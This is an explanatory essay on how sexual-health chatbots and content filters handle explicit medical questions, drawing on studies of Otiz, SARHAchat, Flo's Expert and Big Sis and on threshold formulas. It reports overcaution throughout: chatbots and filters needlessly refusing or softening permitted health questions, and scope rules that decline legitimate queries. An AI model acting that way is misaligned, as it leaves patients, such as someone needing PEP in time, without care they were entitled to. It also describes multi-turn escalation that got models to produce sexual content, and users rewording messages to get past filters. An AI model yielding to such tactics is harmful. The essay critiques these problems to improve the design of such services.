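Many people prefer to consult a human. *Health chatbots acceptability moderated by perceived stigma and severity* (Miles, West and Nadarzynski, 2021) describes a 2019 survey experiment in which 237 people in the UK rated a consultation with a general practitioner as the most acceptable option. About two-thirds of the participants were over 45 and nearly three-quarters were women, and chatbots were much cruder then. *A Perspective on Home-Based Sexual Health Care* is more relevant to the man with the broken condom. It reports that men who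 have sex with men preferred to talk to a professional by telephone or webcam. It also suggests that a chatbot may help people who find it hard to contact a professional.

If embarrassment is what brings people to the chatbot, its users will include a large share of those least willing to repeat the question to a doctor. The people most likely to receive a referral would then be the least likely to act on it, though no study has tested this directly. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) caution in *Disclosure is not destigmatization* that, in mental health, finding it easier to confide in an AI does not mean that the stigma has gone. The man may type "I bottomed" to a chatbot without hesitation and still be unable to say it at a reception desk. A good answer could give him a sentence to use there, such as "I need PEP for a sexual exposure last night", so that he can save the details for a private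 room.

### What 18 users asked and held back

For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who had asked general-purpose chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fourteen were women and four were non-binary, and all were assigned female at birth. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Their questions covered topics ranging from periods and contraception to STIs and at-home abortion.

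Ten of the 18 participants had made health decisions based on what a chatbot told them, such as booking appointments, changing contraception or managing symptoms, in one case during an abortion at home. In the paper's results, participants commonly described checking new information elsewhere and only four made no attempt to, although its discussion says that participants often relied solely on chatbots for such decisions. Since the chatbots' answers affected what people did, a missing answer could too.

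Fifteen participants had withheld information, such as their names, ages or details of their health. Abortion was the main subject they avoided or worried about. Of those living under abortion bans, six said they would not ask a chatbot about it, and only two had asked or would ask. Where abortion was legal, five would ask and four would not. One woman said, "I wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage, but I didn't." Three participants briefly mentioned STIs as a sensitive subject because of stigma.

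Some participants also feared that chatbots would censor information, particularly on abortion and birth control, depending on which state the user lived in. One, in Washington, wondered whether ChatGPT was barred in some states from explaining how to induce an abortion. Another, in Ohio, said that chatbots usually respond to the subject by telling the user to see a healthcare provider, and attributed this to the law. If chatbots do respond this way, they are softening the answer. But Kaleva and colleagues did not test for censorship by sending identical questions from accounts in different states, so they showed only that a few people in a small sample were worried about it.

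Fear of censorship can harm patients even when the model would have answered them. A patient who expects a refusal may not ask, and counts of refusals don't include questions that were never asked.

### Euphemisms and giving up

One interview participant left her age, location and cycle length out of her questions to protect her privacy from data collection, and noticed that she got general information back. A patient who has just seen "content blocked" has a similar reason to leave details out.

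To get past the filter, the man with the broken condom might delete "anal" and write, "We had an accident with protection last night." This message leaves out that the condom broke and that the sex was anal. A follow-up question from the model would solve the problem if he dared to answer it. But the model might instead respond as if he were worried about pregnancy, and the operator's records would show a successful reply.

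A patient whose question is blocked might also give up. This is hard to study because the conversation just ends, as it does when patients get what they needed. No one has measured either giving up or switching to euphemisms after a block for sexual-health questions. With patients' consent, a clinic could look for both by checking its records for what people write after a blocked message and asking a sample of them what they did next.

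### When a confident answer is worse

A wrong answer can do more harm than a referral. If a chatbot tells the man that one exposure is nothing to worry about, or that a negative test tomorrow will rule out infection, he has a reason to stay at home. A refusal would at least have left him worried. One participant in Kaleva and colleagues' study said that she trusted the chatbot's information and never questioned it. Another described a chatbot listing places to get an abortion that could not legally provide one, an error that could lose a day for someone with a deadline.

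Recent models answer standard STI questions accurately on average, but a patient can still receive a wrong answer. Some decisions also need facts that a chatbot can't establish. For example, before prescribing PEP, a clinician checks the patient's kidneys, liver and other medicines. Common antacids and multivitamins can stop the body from absorbing the preferred drugs properly, and if the patient has hepatitis B, stopping PEP suddenly can cause a flare of that infection. A chatbot that told a patient to take a friend's leftover HIV tablets could do serious harm.

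This is a good reason to leave the prescription to a clinician, but a weak reason to withhold the deadline. Wrongly reassuring him is also the more serious mistake, because he could get HIV. If the chatbot sends him to hospital and he turns out not to need PEP, he loses a night's sleep and perhaps, in the United States, the price of an emergency visit.

A chatbot can also mislead the man by treating the deadline as too strict. If he asks on Wednesday, it might tell him that it is too late and there is nothing more to do. Tanner and colleagues do not recommend PEP after 72 hours, but they acknowledge that some experts favour a longer window. They still want such patients to have an HIV test, advice about PrEP and a plan for follow-up tests, so he should go to a clinic even on Wednesday.

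## Chatbots built for sexual-health counselling

A clinic that wants a chatbot to tell a man whose condom broke about PEP can pay to use a general-purpose language model and add its own instructions, medical documents and checks, rather than train a model itself. Otiz works this way, and its makers complained that current models might censor some words.

### How Otiz adapts GPT-4

Mehta and colleagues took a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and shaped its behaviour with written prompts, grouped into four modules:

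- STI information: asks about the main complaint, considers possible diagnoses, asks follow-up questions one at a time, then explains the likely condition, the tests and the treatment.
- Emotion recognition: starts after the diagnosis, judges from the user's messages how they feel, and adjusts the replies.
- Stress detection: asks questions to find out whether the news may have caused acute stress disorder, a severe short-term reaction to a shock.
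- Psychotherapy: offers breathing exercises, muscle relaxation and help with distressing thoughts.

A further component suggests questions, which the user can select or ignore.

A deterministic finite automaton controls the movement between modules. This is a system with a fixed list of states and a rule, usually written δ, for moving between them:

next state = δ(current state, input)

In Otiz's automaton, the same state and input always lead to the same next state. After a diagnosis, for example, Otiz moves on to the user's emotions, and a new medical question takes the user back to the STI module. GPT-4 writes the replies, so the automaton controls the course of the conversation but not the wording. The software must also classify each input, and if it mistakes a medical question for a sign of distress, the automaton will move to the wrong module.

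The system prompt describes Otiz as an "Expert venereologist physician", a doctor who specialises in STIs, and as "witty" and "warm and kind". This persona establishes a medical context, which may make the model less likely to treat sexual words as a request for pornography. It could also lead a patient to think that a doctor is answering, so the prompt requires Otiz to always recommend a professional evaluation. To prevent softened answers, it also requires Otiz to give a diagnosis or a list of possible ones and to avoid vague statements.

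The model rates the user's language from 1 to 10 and adapts its own to match, but never goes below level 4, to stay professional. A man who describes his symptoms crudely should get a relaxed reply in plain words, though not an equally crude one.

### What the test of Otiz found

Two experts wrote 30 opening messages that imitated patients' language, five for each of six conditions. Another 23 venereologists then played the patients and graded the conversations from 0 to 5. Two of them independently assessed each message, which gave 60 evaluations. The table shows the average scores.

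| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Relevance | Correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genital herpes | 4.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Gonorrhoea, chlamydia or urinary infection | 4.6 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Genital warts | 4.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Early syphilis | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Thrush of the penis | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Penile cancer | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Otiz was good at recognising STIs but less good at keeping to the point. Thirteen of the 23 doctors complained that it repeated itself, and ten that it gave irrelevant details. Seven said it spent too long on mental health and had difficulty returning to the case. This may be a result of its design, since three of its four modules deal with emotions.

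Mehta and colleagues call Otiz's complete lack of misinformation its best strength. Yet Otiz received a perfect score for correct information even on penile cancer, the condition it diagnosed worst. A chatbot that mistakes a man's cancer for thrush can harm him even if everything it tells him about thrush is true.

The test cannot show that Otiz solved the problem of censored words, because the researchers did not send the same messages to plain ChatGPT or count refusals or blocked words. The high scores make frequent refusals unlikely, but plain GPT-4 might have answered just as well. If anything, the result is weak evidence against the complaint, because a general-purpose model discussed genital symptoms in patients' language once it had suitable instructions. None of the six conditions was HIV, so the doctors did not test advice about PEP. The researchers call for blinded comparisons with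 general chatbots.

### Comparisons with plain models

Two later projects made such comparisons, with opposite results. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SARHAchat*, describe a chatbot from the University of North Carolina that helps people choose a contraceptive. It runs on GPT-4 and leads the user through five stages:

1. What the user wants and has used before.
2. Preferences, such as which side effects they would accept.
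3. Medical history.
4. A recommendation.
5. A summary to download and show to a clinician.

Before the chatbot replies, software looks up relevant passages in a collection based on CDC guidance and adds them to the prompt. With this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, the model relies less on its training data. The prompt also includes reasoning steps that clinicians helped write, such as weighing the user's preferences against their medical history.

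Medical experts assessed 169 conversations with SARHAchat and 169 with an earlier version, which gave ChatGPT the user's questions and the documents with only simple prompts. The earlier version failed the safety assessment in 25 conversations and SARHAchat in three. In 13 of the 25 failures, the earlier version recommended a contraceptive that was unsuitable for the user's health, which SARHAchat never did. But the conversations were about contraception rather than STIs, and the experts did not record refusals as a separate kind of failure.

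In *A Conversational Agent for Providing Personalized Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) Support*, Sayed, Park and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that looked up facts in health agencies' material and other people's experiences in posts on the discussion site Reddit. Seven people rated its answers to real Reddit questions alongside those of plain Gemini and Reddit users, without knowing which was which. Plain Gemini did better than the purpose-built chatbot on eight of ten criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and on all but empathy and tone.

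The raters preferred the general model's clearly structured answers, but they came from the researchers' personal networks and university and may have been better at judging clarity than medical accuracy. SARHAchat may have gained more from its design because contraceptive advice depends on checking a person's illnesses against a known list of the methods unsuitable for each. Questions on Reddit are more varied, and answers assembled from several retrieved passages can be disjointed.

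Sayed and colleagues did not count how often their chatbot refused to answer, but one of its replies referred to a friend's "recent unprotected anal sex" and advised an STI test. A general-purpose model can evidently use such language when given suitable instructions. The team plans to add "denial capabilities", so the finished chatbot may refuse more often than the prototype.

### When a service's own rules decline too much

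Like the Azure chatbot in Melbourne, a purpose-built chatbot can decline questions that its underlying model could answer. *Safety-focused development and evaluation of an LLM sexual well-being chatbot for women* (McGee, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes Expert, a chatbot in the app of the women's health company Flo. Users could reach Expert only after starting the app's sexual wellness programme, and it was meant to educate them, not to diagnose them or give emergency advice.

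Flo's doctors wrote medical rules for Expert, and its product team wrote rules on tone and other behaviour. Each rule came with examples of good and bad replies and the reasons for them. A second model, Critic, checked replies against the same rules. Flo then tested the system in stages:

| Stage | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critic judges prepared good and bad replies | 84% of its flags were right, and it caught 96% of bad replies |
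| 2 | Expert answers invented conversations | 8 of 820 replies clinically inaccurate |
| 3 | Five doctors try to expose weaknesses | 6 of 360 inaccurate |
| 4 | Release to about 3% of eligible users | 47 of 5,195 reviewed interactions inaccurate (0.90%) |

In the last stage, reviewers judged that 11 of 5,195 interactions could have caused minor harm, two could have caused significant harm, and none could have caused major harm. Flo's limit for major harm was one in 5,000 interactions. If the true rate were at that limit, there would still be about a 35% chance of finding no case in 5,195 interactions. Flo would have needed about 15,000 interactions without a case to be 95% confident that the rate was below its limit. Critic also missed some inaccurate or unsafe replies to real users, so clinicians had to keep reading conversations.

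McGee and colleagues, who all work for or advise Flo, did not report how often Expert wrongly declined a question. They counted incomplete and irrelevant replies as inaccurate, so the 47 inaccurate replies could include some needless refusals. But they would have counted a refusal that followed the rules as correct, and one rule required Expert to decline questions about any symptom or medical condition outside the programme.

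Flo gives a bad and a good example reply to the question "How is endometriosis diagnosed?" The bad reply mentions laparoscopy, a type of keyhole surgery. In the good reply, Expert says it can discuss only the programme's content and suggests a healthcare provider if the user is worried. If the programme does not cover gonorrhoea, a woman who asks about its symptoms should get the same reply. Flo chose a narrow scope to reduce risk, and this probably does reduce wrong answers, but the 0.90% error rate does not count the women who got no answer.

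Girl Effect's *Building with GenAI* (2025) describes Big Sis, a chatbot for girls and young women in South Africa that covers sexual, reproductive and mental health. In early tests, some users felt anxious when Big Sis told them that a question related to its subjects was out of scope. Girl Effect therefore designed a filter that would let borderline questions through.

The gate relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is higher the closer they are in meaning. Each message passes through up to three checks:

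1. If its similarity to the average of Girl Effect's approved content is at least 0.30, the chatbot answers.
2. Otherwise, the software compares it with each piece of content separately. If any similarity reaches 0.34, the chatbot answers.
3. Otherwise, a language model decides whether the question belongs to the chatbot's subjects. If not, the user gets a fixed message inviting a different question.

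A question therefore has to fail all three checks before Big Sis declines it. Girl Effect compared this gate with a language model working alone:

| | Language model alone | All three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant questions let through | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Irrelevant questions declined | 94.4% | 77.8% |

The model alone had declined "Does prevention make you vomit or have a running tummy", in which "prevention" presumably means contraception. The percentages match 48 of 54 relevant questions accepted by the model alone and 61 of 62 by the full gate, so Girl Effect seems to have used slightly different sets. On those figures, needless refusals fell from six to one. The full gate let more irrelevant questions through, but that seems better than turning away a girl who is worried about side effects.

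### The same words can bring help

Suppose a woman writes, "My boyfriend forced me to have anal sex." Microsoft's definitions put rape in the high-severity category, so its default filter may block her message. A counselling service can detect the same words and reply with a helpline number. The two systems could use the same classifier and differ only in what they do after a match.

SARHAchat's makers have chosen the second approach. *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool* (Brennan, 2026), a plan for the chatbot's next study, lists two groups of messages that SARHAchat should recognise. One concerns urgent medical needs, such as STI symptoms, possible exposure to an STI or emergency contraception. The other concerns danger, including sexual assault, partner violence, trafficking and mental health crises. The chatbot should respond supportively,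 explain that it cannot assess or diagnose the user, and refer them to a clinician or a suitable helpline. It may also give general information about STI testing and treatment.

Wrongly flagging a message does less harm if the chatbot responds by offering extra help instead of blocking the message. Girl Effect trained a small classifier to find messages in which users disclosed recent serious harm or a risk of more. It caught 86% of such messages, but only 59% of its flags were right. If the software had blocked every flagged message, about four in ten of the blocked messages would have been about something else. Instead, Big Sis answered as usual and added a suggestion to speak to a counsellor, so users whose messages were wrongly flagged only had to read an extra line. Even so, Girl Effect went back to an older method for the wider release, because its staff and the girls disagreed about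 which disclosures were sensitive.

A referral can still fail the patient if it replaces the urgent part of the answer. The man with the broken condom needs to be told to go tonight, as well as which clinic to go to. Brennan plans to record safety responses separately from technical failures and to treat them as intended behaviour. This will keep a referral from being mistaken for a crash, but it could hide needless interruptions of routine questions unless someone reads the conversations. The pilot, which has no comparison group, is expected to begin in January 2027 with 75 people aged 18 to 25 who can become pregnant and live in rural parts of North and South Carolina.

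Some chatbots help connect users with care. Tao, Pavlick and colleagues built CHIA, described in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Chatbot to Enhance HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2026), to counsel people about PrEP. It searches for providers within 30 miles of the user's postcode and can send the chosen clinic an encrypted referral. Users can also ask for a person, who contacts them within one business day. That is fast enough for PrEP, but someone who needs PEP on a Saturday night can't wait until Monday. *Building a safe, accurate AI companion* (Morris, Maricich and colleagues, 2025) describes an HIV chatbot on WhatsApp that connects young women in South Africa with clinicians.

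### What a deployer cannot change

All these additions depend on a model that another company trained and may also filter.

| Part of the system | What a clinic can do | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Explain the medical setting and ask for plain words | Company rules that rank above it |
| Documents | Supply current guidelines and clinic details | Whether the model repeats the explicit parts |
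| Provider's filter | Change the settings that the provider offers | Protections that the provider keeps |
| Model | Choose one that answers its patients' questions | How the company trained it, and how long it stays available |

On Azure, for example, a small clinic can relax the sexual category but probably can't get permission to turn the filter off. If the filter blocks the woman's message about her boyfriend, the model can't follow the prompt's instruction to offer a helpline. A clinic can reduce this risk by having its own software check messages for mentions of assault or a broken condom before sending them to the provider. The software could then show a reply clinicians wrote in advance, even if the provider's filter blocks the patient's message.

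Even services for professionals can block sexual content. In *Why is my sensitive content getting blocked?*, Spencer tells users of the clinical assistant BastionGPT that reports on sexual misconduct or child protection may be cut short or refused. Spencer attributes this to safety training by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is a vendor's explanation of its own product's failures, and the timeouts that the page also mentions could have other causes.

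A clinic can also create new problems by adding a ready-made filter, though it can replace that filter if needed. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive-health information on social media, reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. Llama Guard flagged replies mostly as specialised advice, although they were meant to give medical information. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, rarely raised false alarms.

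According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the version of GPT-4 used in the Otiz test was due to shut down on October 23, 2026. Otiz's makers can move it to a newer model, but the 2024 scores would not show how that model responds to the same prompts. McGee and colleagues likewise warn that changes to the underlying model or to "provider safety layers" could alter their chatbot's behaviour and require new tests.

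Extra training does not solve this. Tao and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 2,000 conversations so that their chatbot, CHIA, would use motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. Staff gave 296 of its replies an average of 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, though they did not score refusals. But OpenAI will retire GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, along with the versions that customers have trained. It announced this in October 2026, three months ahead, on a page where it also promises at least six months' notice for generally available models.

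OpenAI is also closing its self-service system for training models. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new training after January 6, 2027, so a clinic can't count on it to train needless refusals out of an OpenAI model. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through the old and new models before switching. A sexual-health service should include questions in patients' own slang and check the answers for refusals as well as errors.

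A clinic that downloads a model such as Llama can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but it must pay for the computers and take on the safety work that a provider would otherwise do.

### Advertisements that cannot name the service

Filters can also keep people from discovering a chatbot. *Perils and promise providing information on sexual and reproductive health* (McMahon, Fetters and colleagues, 2023) describes Nurse Nisa, a WhatsApp service in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that covers abortion, contraception and gender-based violence. Users type short codes to choose from a menu and receive replies that experts wrote in advance, so there is no language model that could refuse a question.

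The reproductive-rights organisation Ipas and the technology company Dimagi, which made Nurse Nisa, advertised the chatbot on Facebook. Use rose with each social media campaign and dropped sharply when the advertising ended. But Facebook, which combines automated and human review, often rejected legitimate information about abortion or contraception as adult content, controversial content, or illegal or adult products and services. It also restricted most of this information for users under 18.

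The team responded by removing words such as "contraception", "pregnancy" and "abortions" from its advertisements. One revised advertisement gave the WhatsApp number and called the chatbot "confidential, secure and free", but its main text did not explain what the chatbot was for. McMahon and colleagues, who work for Ipas, think many people who needed the service probably never found it. They did not measure this or report how many advertisements Facebook rejected.

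Nurse Nisa still attracted more than 7,000 users between April 2021 and 2023. More of them opened the message about emergency contraception than any other message. Emergency contraception works best soon after sex, and someone who needed it that day could have scrolled past the advertisement without realising Nurse Nisa could help.

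## Choosing how much to filter

Any filter that blocks pornography will also block some patients. A service therefore has to decide how many wrongly blocked patients it would accept to prevent one harmful reply. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide how likely an illness must be before they treat it. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) trace the first formal analyses of that choice to papers from 1975 onwards.

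### The threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a message is a harmful request, such as one for pornography. Let *H* be the harm of answering a harmful request, and *B* the harm of blocking a real patient. Assume for now that blocking a harmful request does no harm, and neither does answering a patient.

- Expected loss from answering: *p* × *H*
- Expected loss from blocking: (1 − *p*) × *B*

Blocking is better only when the first figure is larger than the second, which means:

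*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. With *H* = 20 and *B* = 1, one harmful reply is as bad as blocking 20 patients, and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If *B* rises to 5, one harmful reply is as bad as blocking four patients, and the threshold is 5/25, or 20%.

A school's maths tutor and an STI clinic could reasonably choose these two values of *B*. A pupil loses little if the tutor won't discuss anal sex but says whom to ask, while a patient turned away by the clinic could miss the deadline for PEP. If a message has a 10% chance of being harmful, the tutor should block it and the clinic should answer it. With a shared threshold of 5%, the clinic would turn away nine patients for every harmful request it stopped among these messages, while at 20% the tutor would answer messages the school wants blocked.

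Harmful requests are probably rarer at a clinic, so the same word also gives a lower *p* there. Suppose "anal" is ten times as common in requests for pornography as in other messages. If 5% of all messages to a public chatbot are harmful, a message containing the word has a 34% chance of being harmful. If only 0.5% of messages at a clinic are harmful, the chance falls to about 5%.

Little is known about what share of messages to sexual-health services ask for pornography. When Sharma and colleagues sorted their Nepali chatbot's replies by topic, 0.20% were about pornography. Some of the questions behind those replies were probably harmless, but people may also ask for pornography more often at home than in a workshop.

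A clinic may need more than one threshold. Dominitz and Manski point out that the best threshold can differ from person to person, although medical guidelines commonly use one for everybody. A question about a condom that broke last night has a much higher *B* than one about the history of syphilis. If *B* is 20 for the urgent question, the clinic should answer unless the message is more likely than not to be harmful.

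### Finding the values and the cutoff

The formula does not set the values of *H* and *B*. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that no set of values is right for everyone, but a model's decisions always imply one. They studied emergency triage, where the same formula gives the probability above which a model should send a patient to hospital. They asked models how likely each patient was to need emergency care, and separately what the patient should do. From the two answers they calculated how much more weight each model gave to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary referral. The results varied widely between models, and even between reasoning settings of the same model.

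An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases. Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, the model the service reportedly used, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as serious as making an unnecessary referral. GPT-5-mini then caught a roughly 50% higher share of emergencies than the service had, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

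A clinic could try the same approach by stating in its system prompt how serious a needless refusal is compared with a pornographic reply. It would have to check the effect, because in the triage test Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than instructed, and some smaller models hardly adjusted when they ran without reasoning.

Most of the models also gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a stated 20% did not reliably mean one case in five. A classifier's score can mislead in the same way, so a clinic shouldn't set its filter to 0.20 just because the formula gives 20%. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff from cases that local experts have reviewed. In this invented example, clinicians have reviewed 1,000 messages, 10 of them harmful requests, and use *H* = 20 and *B* = 5.

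| Cutoff | Harmful requests missed | Patients blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 40 | 20 + 200 = 220 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 8 | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 1 | 140 + 5 = 145 |

The clinic should choose 0.80, although 0.50 would catch more harmful requests.

Changing the cutoff only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a standard measure, *d′*, to separate how strict a model is from how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones:

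*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A filter that stops 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones has a *d′* of about 2.6. A filter that stops 98% and 30% has about the same *d′*, so it is stricter but no better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of mistake, a service needs a better classifier, more information about the message or a different kind of reply.

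### A factual answer as the third choice

A chatbot can also give the facts without writing anything erotic, which is why *OR-Bench* (2024) called refusal "a false binary."

Suppose someone writes to a clinic, "Tell me exactly what happens when two guys have anal sex for the first time." The writer may be nervous about his first time, or he may want a sexual story. A factual reply covering condoms, lubricant, going slowly, stopping if it hurts, and PrEP would help him if he is nervous but would probably disappoint him if he wants a story.

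If such a reply leaves a tenth of each harm, the expected losses at *p* = 20%, *H* = 20 and *B* = 5 are:

| Choice | From harmful requests | From patients' unmet needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Block | 0 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 4 |
| Factual answer | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.8 |

With these values, the factual answer is best when *p* is between about 3% and 69%. The chatbot should answer in full if *p* is below that range and block if it is above.

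The result depends on the reply meeting most of the patient's need. The chatbot can leave out erotic content and still name semen and the rectum. If it removes that explicit detail too, the patient might be left with nine-tenths of the harm, and the expected loss would be 0.4 + 3.6 = 4, the same as for blocking him.

A factual answer is also the wrong choice when even a tenth of the harm is too much. If a message might be a request to sexualise a child, *H* could be 1,000. At *p* = 20%, the expected loss would be 20.4 for a factual answer and 4 for a block.

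Users seem to like partial answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 people rated 3,840 replies and preferred partial compliance whatever the user's motive. The paper describes partial compliance as general information "without actionable specifics". That suits a question about explosives, but a patient with a broken condom needs specifics such as the 72-hour limit.

### How OpenAI trains for safe completions

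*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. OpenAI had previously taught models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, but it trained GPT-5 by judging the reply.

It has two stages. First, the model learns from example replies that another model wrote with the relevant safety policy in front of it. These teach it to choose between a direct answer, general guidance that stays within the policy, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes its own replies, and graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*). The reward is their product:

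*r* = *h* × *s*

A reply that seriously breaks the policy has a safety score *s* of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score *h* is low. A reply can also score well on helpfulness by offering good alternatives, so the reward favours doing more than apologising.

For sexual health, much depends on how accurately the graders score answers. Suppose a complete answer about anal sex and PEP gets *h* = 1, but the safety grader misclassifies its wording as a borderline violation and gives *s* = 0.6. The reward is 0.6, while a softened answer with *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1 earns 0.7, so training would favour the softened answer.

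Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and compared GPT-5 with the older o3. In the smaller model, the new training made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and unclear requests, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on unclear requests and 10 points safer on malicious ones.

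People who compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour agreed with the automatic graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%.

These results are good, but the method's own developer ran the tests, and the results provide little evidence about STI advice. Only 9.41% of the prompts were in the category "Erotic", which OpenAI defines there as harmful sexual content. The researchers did not test sexual-health questions separately, and the gain on harmless requests, which include most patients' questions, was small.

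### Other design options

A service can combine several of these measures.

| Option | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole conversation | "He came inside me" counts as an answer to a clinical question | A user can build up a medical pretext |
| Ask a clarifying question | The answer can show what the person needs | Patients may leave, or reveal more than necessary |
| Add clinical terms to slang | The medical meaning becomes easier to recognise | A wrong translation changes the advice |
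| Loosen settings for verified clinical services | Fewer patients are blocked where harmful requests are rare | Small charities may fail the verification, and outsiders may misuse an approved account |
| Send disclosures of assault to help | A victim gets a helpline number instead of an error | The referral may replace the answer or be useless where she lives |
| Say that a filter acted and where to go | The patient knows that the answer is missing | People seeking pornography learn to reword their requests |

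*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in large collections of chats, used a model with a written instruction to remove sexual and other unsuitable conversations. The model was told to consider the overall theme as well as each message, and to exempt "clinically explicit medical terminology" in a health context. A clinic that uses this instruction should add slang to the exemption.

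Jindal and colleagues show how context can also help someone with bad intentions. In their tests of models that are now old, simulated users began innocently and gradually pushed for harmful content, succeeding in 5.7% of conversations limited to five exchanges and 7.9% of those limited to seven. Sexual content was the easiest to obtain, but models told to act as a medical specialist produced it in 11.2% of conversations, compared with 23.6% for a plain assistant, so the medical role did not make them more permissive.

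**Clarifying questions.** Using the same values as before, suppose a chatbot asks a question before answering and a tenth of patients leave. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, half that of the factual answer. But if half of the people seeking pornography pretend to be patients and get a full answer, the expected loss rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 20 = 2. It is safer to give the urgent facts first and then ask.

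A follow-up question should be one whose answer changes the advice, such as "Were you the receptive partner?" Asking "Why do you want to know?" may sound like an accusation. Some of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed felt that follow-up questions led them to disclose more. One said that ChatGPT was the only place that "would proactively ask me for information".

The service's software could add a note explaining slang, for example that "I bottomed last night" usually means receptive anal sex. Keeping the original message lets the model catch a mistaken translation and reply in the patient's own words. The note should flag ambiguous terms, such as "butt sex." The filter should check both the original message and the note, because a request for pornography could look harmless once translated into medical terms. A blocklist would therefore still block the message if the original contains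 a listed word.

**Settings for clinics.** A provider could offer looser settings to any organisation it has confirmed is a health service, whereas Microsoft checks whether the customer has an account manager. The clinic could then replace the general sexual category with its own written policy. The policy for *X-Guard* (2025), a multilingual moderation model, explicitly allows guidance on sexual health. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models enforce a policy supplied with the text, and its sexual scenarios include plain-language material about contraception. A clinic should run a similar test, because a model may not apply a written exemption reliably.

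**Disclosures of assault.** Brennan plans for SARHAchat to explain its limits at the start, not only after a disclosure. The helplines it suggests, such as the National Sexual Assault Hotline, are for people in the United States, so a service elsewhere needs its own list. Someone who reports being raped last night may also need PEP and emergency contraception, so the reply should mention the deadline for each as well as the helpline.

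**Telling the user.** *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in mental health support through a survey of 53 users and professionals and 16 interviews. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated examples of refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07. Together, the two groups rated the short-term effects worse than the long-term ones. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before refusing, word refusals supportively and tailor referrals to the person. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves, and many of the examples came from online complaints and news reports.

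A sexual-health service could write a notice such as this one in advance:

> An automatic filter stopped this message. It makes mistakes, and you may have done nothing wrong. If you might have been exposed to HIV in the past 72 hours, go to an emergency department now and ask about PEP. For anything else, call us on this number.

Researchers are also trying to improve the refusals that models write themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers these refusals towards explanations and alternatives, but deliberately does not change which questions the model refuses. A patient whose question is wrongly refused would still not get an answer, even if the refusal were more helpful.

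### What openness can cost

Some people will use a frank health chatbot for sexual conversation. These conversations cost money, and staff who review the records have to read them. If the chatbot joins in, patients and funders may stop trusting the service. The clinic can forbid the chatbot to roleplay or describe itself sexually without restricting its advice about the user's body.

Teenagers will also use services meant for adults. An erotic reply to a 14-year-old does more harm than the same reply to an adult, so *H* is higher. But *B* may be higher too, because the teenager may have nobody else to ask. A factual answer reduces both harms. If the child mentions an adult partner, the chatbot should also offer help with possible abuse.

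A more open chatbot will give more wrong answers simply because it answers more questions. The formula can include this. If *E* is the average harm from errors when the chatbot answers a real patient, blocking that patient costs only *B* − *E* more than answering, and the threshold becomes:

*p* > (*B* − *E*) / (*B* − *E* + *H*)

With *H* = 20, *B* = 5 and *E* = 1, it falls from 20% to about 17%. If *E* is larger than *B*, the chatbot does patients more harm than good and should not answer such questions, even when every user is genuine. A clinic may decide that this applies to questions about choosing HIV medicines but not to questions about the deadline for PEP.

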